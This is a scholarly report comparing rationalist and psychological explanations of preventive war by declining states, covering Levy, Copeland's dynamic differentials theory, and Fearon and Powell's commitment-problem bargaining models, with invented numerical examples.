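# Loss aversion and rational calculation as explanations of preventive war by declining states

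## The choice a declining state faces

A preventive war is a war that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker if it has to fight or bargain later. The state that strikes is in relative decline, meaning that it is losing power to one particular rival, even if its own army and economy are still growing. The political scientist Jack Levy points out in *Preventive War* (2011) that historians have found this motive in decisions for war over nearly three thousand years. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the trans-Siberian railway would soon let Russia project far more force into East Asia. German military leaders in 1914 feared that by 1917 they might no longer win a two-front war against France and Russia. The wider term "preventive attack" also covers limited strikes, sabotage and cyberattacks meant to stop a rival's future gain in power, such as Israel's bombing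 of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

Scholars explain such decisions in two main ways. Rationalists argue that leaders weigh the odds and the stakes and conclude that war is their best remaining option. Psychological theorists argue that people who see themselves as losing take gambles they would otherwise refuse, and that leaders of declining states are in that position. Both explanations bear on present conflicts. *Putin's Preventive War*, a 2025 article, uses preventive-war theory to interpret Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, could tempt states into war.

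### Prevention and preemption

Levy defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. Leaders who adopt it think it is better to fight now than later, because they fear a weaker bargaining position, rising demands from a stronger rival, and eventually a war on worse terms. The specific dispute between the two states is secondary. Scott Silverstone, who writes on democracies and preventive war, likewise distinguishes wars over concrete issues from wars fought to stop the erosion of relative power.

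A state acts preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), illustrates how this differs from prevention with two Israeli operations: the 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields was preemptive, and the raid on the Iraqi reactor was preventive. Either motive can lead to anything from a single air raid to all-out war, so scale does not distinguish them. However, a preemptor may prefer peace and feel forced to act, while a preventer "wants war" in the sense that it would demand enormous concessions and make few or none of its own to avoid fighting.

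Which state attacks first does not show which had a preventive motive. According to the historian Fritz Fischer, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, was thinking of Britain's reaction and of the German Social Democrats, who he believed would vote money only for a defensive war. A declining state can thus provoke its rival into attacking, and an outside observer would then see only the rival's preemption. Levy recommends examining what the decision makers wanted, because their behaviour alone could fit either prevention or preemption. Both states may even have a preventive motive at once if they read the military trend differently. Levy suggests the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as a possible case, with France afraid of a rising Prussia and Prussia worried about French army reforms.

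Levy has doubts about the phrase "preventive war" because most wars have several causes, and he can think of no historical case in which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive, and keeps the phrase for a strategy or for a war whose primary cause is that motive. He also ties the definition to military power. Jonathan Renshon, who studies the psychology of these decisions, defines the term more broadly, as any action to forestall a grave threat to national security, including a loss of status or prestige. Levy objects that so broad a term makes it harder to tell one cause from another, which is a drawback when trying to establish which cause was at work.

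### What strengthens the preventive motive

Most declining states do not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting nuclear weapons. An explanation of preventive war should therefore show when the motive for it is strong, and Levy starts with what a state would lose by waiting.

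The larger the shift leaders expect, the stronger their reason to fight now, because a much stronger rival could win more in a later war and extract more in peacetime. A shift that looks permanent is more dangerous than one that looks temporary. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to pass, and Levy treats that expectation as the critical factor behind appeasement. Leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise take a rapid rise as a sign of a large one. A rapid rise also leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Even a limited shift can trigger an attack if it carries the rival across a threshold of military power, and the clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons.

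Leaders also ask what the rival will do with its new strength, and a long rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute makes them expect the worst. When Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955, Israeli leaders already believed that a "second round" of war was inevitable. They had also failed to get arms from France or the United States, and a state has less reason to fight if it can build up its forces, secure allies or revive its economy. Levy suspected in 1987, however, that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for their long-term security because alliances change. In a system dominated by two great powers, a declining one has fewer potential allies, and it also has less to fear from third parties if the war weakens it.

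A declining state must weigh the reasons for war against the losses and risks of fighting now. The motive for preventive war grows with the chance of victory and shrinks as expected losses rise, which is why weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones; Japan in 1941 is the important exception. A very large military advantage can also weaken the motive, as Levy noted in 1987, because a weak but growing opponent poses no immediate threat and the stronger state can wait. Leaders considering a limited strike have to judge how the target would respond, whether the strike would destroy the targeted capability, and how long rebuilding would take. If the target could rebuild within a few years, the gain may not be worth the risk.

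Domestic politics can make preventive war more or less likely. Officers tend to push harder for it than civilians do. Bismarck, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", blocked several demands for it from the German military, but after he left office in 1890 the generals gradually prevailed over civilian leaders. Leaders who are losing their hold on power may find war more attractive. Elected leaders have a reason to delay, because a war now would hurt them politically, while the consequences of waiting could fall on their successors. Levy rejects the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars, but he finds it plausible that they are more constrained.

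The rationalist and psychological explanations differ only on the last item on the list, the decision makers' attitude to risk.

### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

Rationalist theories of war usually take their standard of sensible choice under uncertainty from expected utility theory, which Levy describes in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997). For each course of action, the chooser lists the possible outcomes, decides how much each is worth (its utility), multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the products. The chooser then takes the course with the highest total. In the standard theory, the utility of an outcome depends on where the chooser ends up, not on the starting point.

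Suppose someone can either take $100 for certain or toss a fair coin for $200 or nothing. The coin toss is also worth $100 on average. A person who is indifferent between the two is risk-neutral, one who prefers the sure $100 is risk-averse, and one who prefers the coin toss is risk-acceptant. Risk acceptance means choosing a gamble over a certain outcome worth at least as much as the gamble's average.

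Expected utility theory can account for all three people, because utility need not rise in proportion to money. If a person's utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the sure $100 has a utility of 10, and the coin toss has an average utility of about 7.1, half of the square root of 200. This person takes the sure $100 and would trade the toss for as little as $50. If utility is instead the square of the amount, the toss has an average utility of 20,000, against 10,000 for the sure $100, so the person gambles. Both choices are rational under the theory. The game theorist Barry O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, sees this as part of the idea's appeal to foreign policy scholars, who can call Khrushchev risk-acceptant and Brezhnev risk-averse without calling either less rational.

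O'Neill also shows that scholars of war often wrongly infer that a leader was risk-acceptant because the leader chose an uncertain course. Even a cautious leader takes the uncertain course if its expected utility is higher. A cautious person turns down a coin toss for $200 when the alternative is a sure $100, but accepts it when the alternative is a sure $10. To identify risk acceptance, an observer must compare the gamble's average value with the value of the safe course. O'Neill suspects that many authors have instead treated decisions as risky because they failed, since the decisions they cite are mostly ones that leaders came to regret. They are more likely to study the Bay of Pigs, for example, than Kennedy's blockade of Cuba.

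O'Neill's deeper objection is that the prize in a typical decision for war has no common unit. The average of a gamble is meaningful when the prize comes in equal units, such as dollars or bushels of wheat. In war the prize is usually a bundle of security, territory, reputation and domestic support, and nobody can say whether the step from defeat to the status quo is as large as the step from the status quo to victory. There is therefore no neutral standard for judging whether a leader is taking too much risk. Even when the prize can be measured well, whether someone counts as risk-acceptant or risk-averse can depend on the unit. O'Neill describes an investor who is risk-acceptant about an uncertain interest rate. When the same choice is restated as money in hand after ten years of compound interest, the investor is risk-averse at rates above about 6 percent.

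This objection weakens Levy's own 1997 hypothesis that leaders take "excessive" risks to recover losses, meaning more risk than expected value would predict. Calculating expected value would require combining territory, reputation and domestic support into a single value, and there is no agreed way to do that. O'Neill proposes comparing leaders with one another, or one leader with himself at another time, and claiming only that one was more risk-acceptant than the other. Historical evidence could support this weaker claim.

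### The dispute

A declining state chooses between two gambles. War may end in defeat, but waiting is also uncertain, because the decline may stop, the rival may turn out to be moderate, or allies may appear. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought politicians would normally wait, because they rarely stake everything now on a speculative gain in the distant future. That leaves the question of why some of them fight.

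On the rationalist account, a declining state goes to war because the odds and the stakes justify it. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a short teaching page, describes a choice between a destructive but advantageous war today and a less destructive but disadvantageous peace tomorrow. A leader could choose the war without being risk-seeking. This account is incomplete because war destroys things that both sides could have kept, so it must also explain why they did not strike a bargain. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), complains that references to "preventive considerations" do not by themselves amount to a coherent rationalist explanation.

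The psychological explanation is that the state was gambling to avoid a loss. Experiments suggest that people tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses. Levy reports that in typical studies people prefer a gamble to a certain loss even when the gamble's average outcome is 20 to 30 percent worse. He argues that leaders in a crisis often see all their options as bad, so preventive war may appeal to them more than Brodie allowed.

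Evidence that a leader accepted risk would not distinguish between these explanations, since a rational leader may also like risk. Levy concedes that if people always measured gains and losses from the status quo, expected utility theory could account for the experimental pattern with a suitably shaped utility curve. The theory cannot easily account for a leader who, given the same odds and final outcomes, would choose differently after coming to see the choice as one between losses instead of gains. The psychological explanation requires that the leader's choice depend in this way on the reference point, the position from which the leader measures gains and losses. On the rationalist explanation, the leader would have chosen the same war either way.

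### A numerical example

The following example, invented for this report, uses one set of numbers to illustrate both explanations step by step. Two states dispute a good, such as a province that yields revenue, over two periods.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Yield of the disputed good | 100 in each of two periods |
| Holder today | the declining state, which has all of it |
| Declining state's chance of winning a war now | 0.6 |
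| Its chance next period, mild decline | 0.25 |
| Its chance next period, steep decline | 0.1 |
| Cost of a war | 10 to each side |
| Prize for the winner | the good for the periods that remain |
| Discounting | none: a unit next period counts as much as a unit now |

If the declining state fights now and wins, it keeps the good for both periods, worth 200. If it loses, it gets nothing. It pays 10 in either case. The value of war now is therefore

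0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110.

The 110 is an average, and no actual war would end there. The state gets 190 if it wins, which has a probability of 0.6, and −10 if it loses, which has a probability of 0.4. Attitudes to risk matter because these two outcomes differ. A risk-neutral leader would be indifferent between the war and a certain 110. A leader who would turn down the certain 110 and fight even at a 0.5 chance of victory, where the average falls to 90, is risk-acceptant. One who would fight only if the chance were at least 0.7, where the average is 130, is risk-averse. These labels have a clear meaning because the example gives the good a yield in equal units, which O'Neill finds missing from real decisions for war.

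The example varies only one condition on Levy's list, the size of the shift. The declining state's chance of victory drops by 0.35 in the mild case and by 0.5 in the steep one. The example leaves out allies, elections and generals, and assumes the rival's rise will not stall. The declining state's 0.6 chance of winning now is good, but the rival is still strong enough to worry about.

Keeping the good for both periods would be worth 200, well above the 110 the declining state can expect from fighting now, so it has no reason to fight a rival that would leave the good alone. The case for war depends on what the rising state will do next period, when its chance of victory will be 0.75 or 0.9, because it cannot commit today to holding back.

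## Copeland's theory that dominant but declining states start major wars

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland assumes that states are rational, seek security, and cannot be sure of one another's future intentions, including those of a rising state. He concludes that the state most likely to start a major war is the dominant military power, once its leaders expect it to decline. He calls this dynamic differentials theory. The differentials are the gaps in military power between the great powers, and they are dynamic because leaders consider how the gaps are likely to change as well as their present size.

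Copeland defines a major war as one that involves all the great powers, is fought at the highest intensity, and may well eliminate one or more of them. Wei Zongyou (2002), in *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读*, a Chinese review of Copeland's book, reports that ten conflicts meet this definition, from Athens and Sparta to the Cold War. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 does not, although Levy counts it as preventive. The invasion of Iraq and air raids on reactors also fall outside the definition, so applying the theory to them extends it.

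Copeland reaches his conclusion by elimination. A rising state has no reason to attack now, since it can fight later with better odds or get what it wants without fighting. A weak state has no reason to attack because a major war is too destructive to enter without a good chance of winning. That leaves a state that is strong now and expects to be weaker later. According to Wei, Copeland infers that every major war among rational, security-seeking states must be preventive. This is compatible with Levy's view that real wars have several causes, because Copeland's claim holds within a model from which he deliberately excludes glory, ideology and domestic politics.

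### Military, economic and potential power

The theory separates three kinds of power. Military power is what a state can fight with today. Economic power is the total activity of its economy, which gross national product roughly measures. Potential power is whatever a state could eventually turn into output, including its population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

Suppose a state has the best army in the system but half the population and half the industry of a neighbour that has only begun to modernise. The neighbour's army is weak because the country has not yet turned its people and resources into output, or its output into weapons. Once it does, the dominant state cannot win an arms race against it, and spending more on the army only delays being overtaken. A state that led in military, economic and potential power could let a rival gain for a few years and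 then outbuild it, while a state that trailed in all three would be just as afraid but would have little chance of winning a war. The state with the strongest motive for preventive war is therefore one with a superior army but an inferior economy and less potential, because it has a real advantage that it will lose and cannot regain. Wei reports that Copeland sees Germany in this position towards Russia before both world wars.

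Copeland distinguishes three forms of decline and expects a different response to a temporary setback than to a lasting one.

| Form of decline | What happens | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched stagnation | The state's economy, technology and social base keep falling behind | Preventive war |
| Military strength on a weak base | The state leads in military power but trails in economic and potential power | Preventive war |
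| Power oscillation | A rival does well for a while in an arms race or in winning allies | Firm policies or a crisis, but rarely war |

### Two great powers or several

In a multipolar system, which has several great powers, a state that attacks one of them may have to fight the others too. Copeland therefore expects a declining state in such a system to start a major war only if it is far stronger than each of the other great powers. He cites estimates by the political scientists Jacek Kugler and William Domke that Germany was almost as powerful as Britain, Russia and France combined in 1914, and almost twice as powerful as Britain and France combined in 1939–40.

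In a bipolar system, which has only two great powers, no third state is large enough to tip the balance, so a declining state can attack when it is merely equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker. Copeland points to Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs, all pairs that went to war when they were essentially equal. These wars are awkward for classical realists, who hold that a balance of power keeps the peace, and for neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz, who think bipolar systems are more stable than multipolar ones.

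The predictions are as follows:

- The state that brings on a major war is a declining military power. With several great powers, it has marked superiority over each of the others. With two, it may have no superiority at all.
- It acts after its leaders have come to expect decline and while it still has the strength to fight.
- War becomes more likely as the decline looks deeper and harder to avoid, and as the state falls further behind in economic and potential power. The theory ranks situations by danger and does not put a figure on the odds of war.

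Wei describes how Copeland applied his theory to China in 2000. Copeland argued that a rising China had every reason to keep the peace, so the danger depended on how American leaders judged their country's decline. At the time, the United States led in all three kinds of power, and Copeland advised it to continue engagement with China. If China kept growing quickly, he expected the United States to face a much harder choice within ten or twenty years.

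### The leader's trade-off

In Copeland's theory, the leader of a declining state can start a war, start a crisis, deter and contain the rival, do nothing, or reassure and accommodate the rival. The leader picks the option with "the highest expected probability of survival" over the foreseeable future. This account comes from Wikisum's *Copeland*, which quotes the book but is an unsigned set of student notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy.

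Firm policies may slow or stop the decline, but they can set off a spiral of countermeasures that ends in a war neither side planned. Soft policies carry little risk of a spiral but do little about the decline. The leader must therefore estimate how far a firm policy would help, how likely it is to cause an unintended war, and how likely the rival is to attack later if it keeps rising. Copeland's main prediction is that leaders who expect a more severe decline will accept a greater risk of unintended war.

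The numerical example from the previous section can illustrate this if the stake becomes the state's survival instead of a province. The chances of winning a war stay the same: 0.6 now, then 0.25 after a mild decline or 0.1 after a steep one. Assume that the state survives unless it loses a war, and that its leaders see a 0.3 chance of an attack next period. If it waits through a steep decline, its chance of survival is

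1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73.

After a mild decline the figure is 0.775. A war now offers only 0.6, so the state does not attack in either case.

Now suppose the leader can provoke a crisis. If it passes without war, it freezes the military balance, and the state's chance of surviving rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If it gets out of hand, the state fights at today's odds and survives with a probability of 0.6. Where *s* is the risk of unintended war, the crisis offers a chance of survival of

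0.6*s* + 0.88(1 − *s*) = 0.88 − 0.28*s*.

A leader facing the mild decline should provoke the crisis only if the risk *s* is below 0.375, while a leader facing the steep decline should do so if *s* is no more than about 0.54.

War becomes the best option when no crisis could stop the decline and the rival looks more dangerous. If leaders put the chance of a later attack at 0.5, waiting gives the state a 0.625 chance of survival if its decline is mild and 0.55 if it is steep. A war now gives a 0.6 chance, so the state waits if it expects a mild decline and attacks if it expects a steep one.

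In Copeland's theory, a leader's taste for risk does not affect the choice, because only two outcomes count, surviving and not surviving. A cautious leader and a reckless one will both choose whatever makes survival more likely. This is a severe simplification. Leaders also care whether they end up governing a great power or a reduced one, and once such intermediate outcomes count, a cautious leader and a reckless one can choose differently from the same odds.

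The Wikisum notes list five ways decline can lead to war. A declining state may attack outright, or it may use a crisis to justify an attack it already wants. It may provoke a crisis to win concessions and, when that fails, prefer war to the old status quo. It may have preferred the status quo all along but fight because backing down would now make it look weak. Or it may preempt an attack it believes is coming. Only the first two begin with a decision for war, so the absence of such a decision does not rule out decline as the cause.

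### Theories of rising challengers

A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin blame the rising state instead. In their hegemonic stability theory, the leading state keeps order because the order serves its interests. War breaks out when a second-ranked state rises to near equality and fights for the status and rewards it lacks under that order.

Copeland objects that a rising state would do better to wait, because even a state that wants prestige more than security will gain more prestige, with smaller losses, by fighting at the peak of its power. He adds that Germany started each world war only after its leaders foresaw decline, and that a declining great power brought on each of the seven major wars before 1900. The argument about waiting assumes that the rising state can wait safely, but if dominant states are as prone to preventive war as Copeland believes, a rising state has some reason to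 attack first.

Part of the disagreement is over which two states to compare. Organski and Kugler conclude that Germany had clearly surpassed Britain by 1913, which makes it a successful challenger to Britain, while on Copeland's reading it was losing ground to Russia. Copeland argues that a theory about only the top two states makes sense in bipolarity but not in Europe after 1556, where leaders also had to think about the third, fourth and fifth powers. Organski and Kugler found that the world wars came after Germany had overtaken Britain, contrary to their theory's prediction. They responded by comparing alliances instead of single states, and a statistical study by Woosang Kim found major wars at points of rough equality only when it counted allies. Copeland takes this as a concession that Germany was stronger than any other single power, but the dispute over who wanted war, and why,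 remains.

### Did leaders believe that decline was inevitable?

The theory holds only if leaders saw their decline as deep and unavoidable before they acted. Copeland looks for evidence of this in British, French, German, Austrian and American archives, and the 1914 documents are the most important test of the theory. Wei admires the research but expects some readers to reject its conclusion that worry about Russian growth was the main source of both world wars.

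Other critics doubt that documents can settle the matter. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, discuss Copeland's later book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which adds leaders' expectations of future trade to his theory and again plays down domestic politics. Benjamin Fordham argues that domestic politics can determine which leaders make the decision. Japan's leaders may not have talked about domestic pressure before Pearl Harbor, but assassinations and other pressures had helped to bring together a group so committed to great-power status that it chose a war many of its members expected to lose. Other leaders might have seen the same trends and decided differently.

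Copeland defends holding leaders and domestic politics constant as a way to find out how much power trends explain alone. In the later book he goes further and claims that domestic processes "hardly ever" matter in decisions about war and peace. One government's archives are weak evidence for that claim, because they rarely show what different leaders would have done. Fordham also thinks that leaders' patience and acceptance of risk are bound to affect how they value the future. Jeffrey Taliaferro, who debated the theory with Copeland in the journal *Security Studies* in 2001, makes this kind of factor central in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* (2004), where he attributes risky interventions by great powers to leaders' aversion to losing power, status or prestige.

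### Measuring expected decline

A scholar who knows that a war broke out can easily find pessimistic memoranda from the years before it and conclude that leaders expected decline. Copeland's division of power reduces this risk somewhat, because scholars can measure population, output and raw materials without reference to the war. But the theory depends on what leaders expected, and the same figures can support different expectations. Patrick Shea, another contributor to the 2016 roundtable, complains that Copeland does not really explain how far ahead states look. A leader planning thirty years ahead may see a fatal decline that one planning five years ahead does not.

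The trade-off between firm and soft policies makes the theory harder to test. If a declining state stays at peace, a defender of the theory can always say that its leaders feared a spiral or did not expect the rival to attack. This explanation is credible only if the evidence for the leaders' estimates comes from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. The timing of the decision is another check, because leaders who expect decline should act before they lose their advantage.

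Fordham found related weaknesses in the 2015 book. Copeland reports that 86.7 percent of his cases support his theory, but he does not define a great power or give a rule for where one case ends and the next begins. He counts eleven cases in the Cold War and one in the Napoleonic Wars, and dividing the cases differently would change the percentage.

### States that declined in peace

The 13 cases in *The Origins of Major War* are all wars or dangerous confrontations: the two world wars, seven earlier major wars, the start of the Cold War, two Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis. They can show that declining states started these conflicts, but not how often declining states start wars, which a leader or an adviser would want to know.

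Fordham makes this objection to the later book, which omits the peaceful relations between Britain and the United States after their border crisis over Venezuela in 1895–96. Copeland's answer in the book is to also study the years before each crisis, to see whether war planning and tension rose and fell with the supposed causes. This helps, but Fordham points out that every one of those periods still ended in a crisis or war.

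Copeland's theory can explain some peaceful declines. Britain in the 1890s faced several great powers and had no marked superiority over all of them on land, so it did not meet his condition for starting a major war. The Soviet Union in the late 1980s is harder to explain, because it was one of two great powers and was declining steeply. In Copeland's theory, even the weaker of two great powers may attack under those conditions. A defender could reply that a nuclear war would have destroyed the Soviet state more surely than decline would. That reply fits the survival rule, but it implies that the power trend had little effect on whether a state started a war once both sides had large arsenals.

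The rising state's behavior also matters. In the roundtable *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, Stacie Goddard credits Joshua Shifrinson's book *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* with explaining why rising powers treat declining ones in different ways, whereas earlier realists had concentrated on the declining state. In Copeland's model, this behavior affects the declining state's leader's estimate of the probability of a later attack. If that estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the numerical example, that state no longer has a reason to start a war, even when its decline is steep.

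## Why the rising state cannot buy peace

A rising state has good reason to avert a preventive war, since it would have to fight before it has grown strong. The declining state would also benefit if the rising state could make a believable promise of restraint, because war is costly for both. Fearon argues that any rationalist explanation of war must therefore show why two states that know what a war will cost fail to reach an agreement both would prefer.

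### Why some settlement should beat war

Fearon imagines two players bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. It exists because fighting would cost the players a total of $40 that they could otherwise share.

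In the example of the disputed province, war now is worth 110 to the declining state and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to the rising state, a total of 180. Peace would leave 200 to divide. Both states would therefore prefer peace to war under any settlement that gives the declining state between 110 and 130 over the two periods.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the states estimate it differently. The prize must be divisible, or the states must be able to compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. The leaders must be risk-neutral or risk-averse. Fearon compares a risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception.

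Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the last two assumptions are unnecessary. Suppose that nobody can divide the province and that both leaders enjoy gambling. They could still draw lots for it, with a 0.6 chance for one state and 0.4 for the other, and avoid the losses of war. Even leaders who enjoy risk should prefer that lottery to fighting. But the loser of the draw would have no reason to hand over the province. A leader's taste for risk therefore cannot fully explain a war between otherwise rational states, because something must also prevent them from drawing lots instead.

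### How a power shift removes the settlement

Fearon and Powell both argue that the obstacle is a commitment problem. A settlement that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it, and no authority above the states can enforce it.

The numerical example has to be solved backwards, starting with the next period, when the rising state is stronger and sets the terms. It leaves the declining state just enough that fighting isn't worthwhile. In the current period, the rising state's best offer is to demand nothing, which lets the declining state keep the full yield of 100.

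| | Mild decline | Steep decline |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's later chance of victory | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Its yield this period under peace | 100 | 100 |
| What it can get next period | 0.25 × 100 − 10 = 15 | 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 |
| Best available peace | 115 | 100 |
| War now | 110 | 110 |
| Decision | Peace | War |

Under steep decline, the rising state would rather make a concession than fight. If it promised its rival 10 next period, the declining state would do as well from peace as from war, and the rising state would end up with 90 instead of the 70 it expects from fighting. But once the next period arrives, the declining state will accept peace even if it gets nothing, since a war would then be worth nothing to it, and the rising state will have no reason to keep its promise. The declining state foresees this, so it fights now. A rising state with another asset worth 10, such as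 gold or a colony, could prevent the war by handing it over immediately.

The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next period unless it received 10, the rising state would agree, because it would get only 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war. But the declining state would not carry out the threat, so the threat does not protect it.

The break-even point is the later chance of victory, *q*, at which peace and war are worth the same:

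100 + (100*q* − 10) = 0.6 × 200 − 10, so *q* = 0.2.

The declining state fights if it expects its chance of victory to fall below 0.2, a drop of more than 0.4. The cost of war is on both sides of the equation and cancels out, because the rising state, once it sets the terms, keeps everything the two states save by not fighting later.

Fearon's own model runs over an unlimited number of periods. The rising state's chance of victory goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂ in one step and stays there. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a unit received next period, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war. The declining state attacks if

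δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

When states are patient, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to 0. If δ is 0.9, a war costs a full period's yield, and the rising state starts with a 0.4 chance of victory, an increase to about 0.46 is enough to cause a war.

In this model the two states agree about who is stronger, which contradicts the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength. They also understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, whereas the leaders in Copeland's theory fear a later attack. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil. In his view, the United States fought to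 prevent that.

### Powell's general condition

The war in the steep case depends on the rising state setting the terms next period. If the declining state could make the final offer instead, it could ask for up to 20, because the rising state would get only 80 by fighting. Peace would then be worth as much as 120 to the declining state, so it would not attack. Powell's condition identifies shifts that lead to war no matter how the states bargain.

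Powell sets the yield of each period at 1 and calls the value of all present and future yields *B*. Let *R*(*t*) be what the rising state can secure for itself at time *t* by fighting, and *D*(*t*) what the declining state can secure. The rising state can give up all of this period's yield. From the next period on, it can credibly promise only what is left after it has taken *R*(*t* + 1), since it could always get that much by force. The declining state therefore fights if

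*D*(*t*) > 1 + δ[*B* − *R*(*t* + 1)].

Because 1 + δ*B* equals *B*, this can be rearranged into Powell's condition:

δ*R*(*t* + 1) − *R*(*t*) > *B* − [*R*(*t*) + *D*(*t*)].

The left-hand side is how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right-hand side is the surplus from peace, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could secure by fighting. When the growth in power is larger than the surplus, no credible offer can prevent war.

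In the two-period example with a steep decline, the rising state's value for war goes from 70 to 80. This increase is smaller than the surplus of 20, so the condition does not hold. If the province also yields 100 in a third period and the odds stay at their new level, the rising state's value for war increases by 60, from 110 to 170, while the surplus is still 20. The declining state expects 170 from fighting now. Peace gives it 100 this period and at most 30 of the remaining 200, so it attacks under any bargaining procedure. Even the mild decline now leads to war, because peace is worth at most 160 to the declining state. A longer future makes the same shift more dangerous because the declining state would face worse terms for longer.

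These calculations assume a risk-neutral leader who estimates the odds correctly, so the war requires neither irrationality nor a taste for risk. In the two-period example, the average payoff from war exceeds the value of peace by only 10, so a leader risk-averse enough to give up more than that to avoid the gamble would choose peace. In the three-period example with a steep decline, the gap is at least 40.

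For very patient states, Powell's condition takes a simpler form. If war destroys a share *d* of the prize and the rising state's chance of victory grows by Δ, the states fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

A war that destroys a tenth of the prize becomes rational once the shift in the odds exceeds about 0.11. If the war destroys a quarter, the shift must exceed one third. A war that destroys half or more is never rational, because the odds cannot shift by more than 1.

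Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. It can also operate inside a government considering a foreign war. A faction that expects victory abroad to keep it in power may reject a settlement that two unified states would have accepted, because its domestic rivals cannot commit to giving it a fair share once they take over.

He also describes a separate way that the cost of deterrence can lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, the United States would have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work. On this logic, a state's temptation to attack depends on the cost of staying armed indefinitely compared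 with the expected cost of removing the threat.

### Slow shifts

The political scientist Colin Krainin has argued that slow shifts in power can end in war too. Powell's condition suggests that a gradual rise is safe because it covers only one period ahead, but his own assumptions can be used to show how a gradual rise can lead to war.

Suppose that war destroys a tenth of the prize and that the future is so long that a few periods' yield hardly counts. The declining state's chance of victory falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in five steps of 0.1, each just under the danger level of 0.11. At the end of the decline, the rising state can secure 81 percent of the prize by force, so the declining state can hope for at most 19 percent. When its chance is 0.2, a war would bring it 18 percent, so it keeps the peace. When its chance is 0.3, a war would bring it 27 percent, so it fights. At 0.4, it foresees that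 war and prefers to fight sooner, at better odds. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the declining state attacks at the start, when a war would bring it 54 percent.

For patient states, then, the total size of the expected shift matters more than its speed. A slow rise helps to the extent that it gives the rising state more time to make concessions while it is still weak. If leaders care a lot about the next few years, those concessions may be enough to prevent war.

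### Hidden arming and uncertain breakthroughs

In the models so far, the shift in power happens on its own, as it might through faster economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons. If a state's rival can see that decision, the threat of preventive war deters the investment, and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal only a finished weapon, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

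An adapted version of the numerical example shows both situations. Assume that the odds of victory stay at 0.6 to 0.4 unless the weaker state arms, and that the two states split each period's yield 60 to 40. Over two periods the stronger state gets 120 and the weaker state 80, more than the 110 and 70 they would expect from war. If the weaker state secretly builds a weapon that cuts its rival's chance of victory to 0.1, it gets 40 now and 100 later, or 140 before the cost of the weapon. If it arms openly, the stronger state attacks and the weaker state gets 70 instead of 80, so it has a reason to arm only if it can do so in secret.

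A stronger state that cannot see what its rival is doing has to act on suspicion. Peace is worth 120 to it if the rival is not arming and 60 if the rival is, while war is worth 110. It should attack once it believes the chance of secret arming is above one in six. At that threshold, five out of six attacks would be on states that were not arming. A state can therefore start a preventive war by mistake even if its reasoning is sound. This matters for judging the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

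The weapon also has to be important enough to make war a danger. Debs and Monteiro compare two costs with the weapon's effect on what the arming state could win in a war. If the effect is smaller than the cost of the investment, the state gains nothing by arming. If it is smaller than the cost of a preventive war, the rival does better to tolerate the weapon. The danger comes from weapons whose effect exceeds both costs and that are easy to hide.

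*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) adds uncertainty about when a weapons programme will succeed. One state invests in nuclear weapons, and the other observes its efforts and progress imperfectly. Without a deal to stop the programme, the observing state attacks only when a breakthrough seems imminent. Whether it attacks in time depends on chance, both in the programme's progress and in what the observer discovers.

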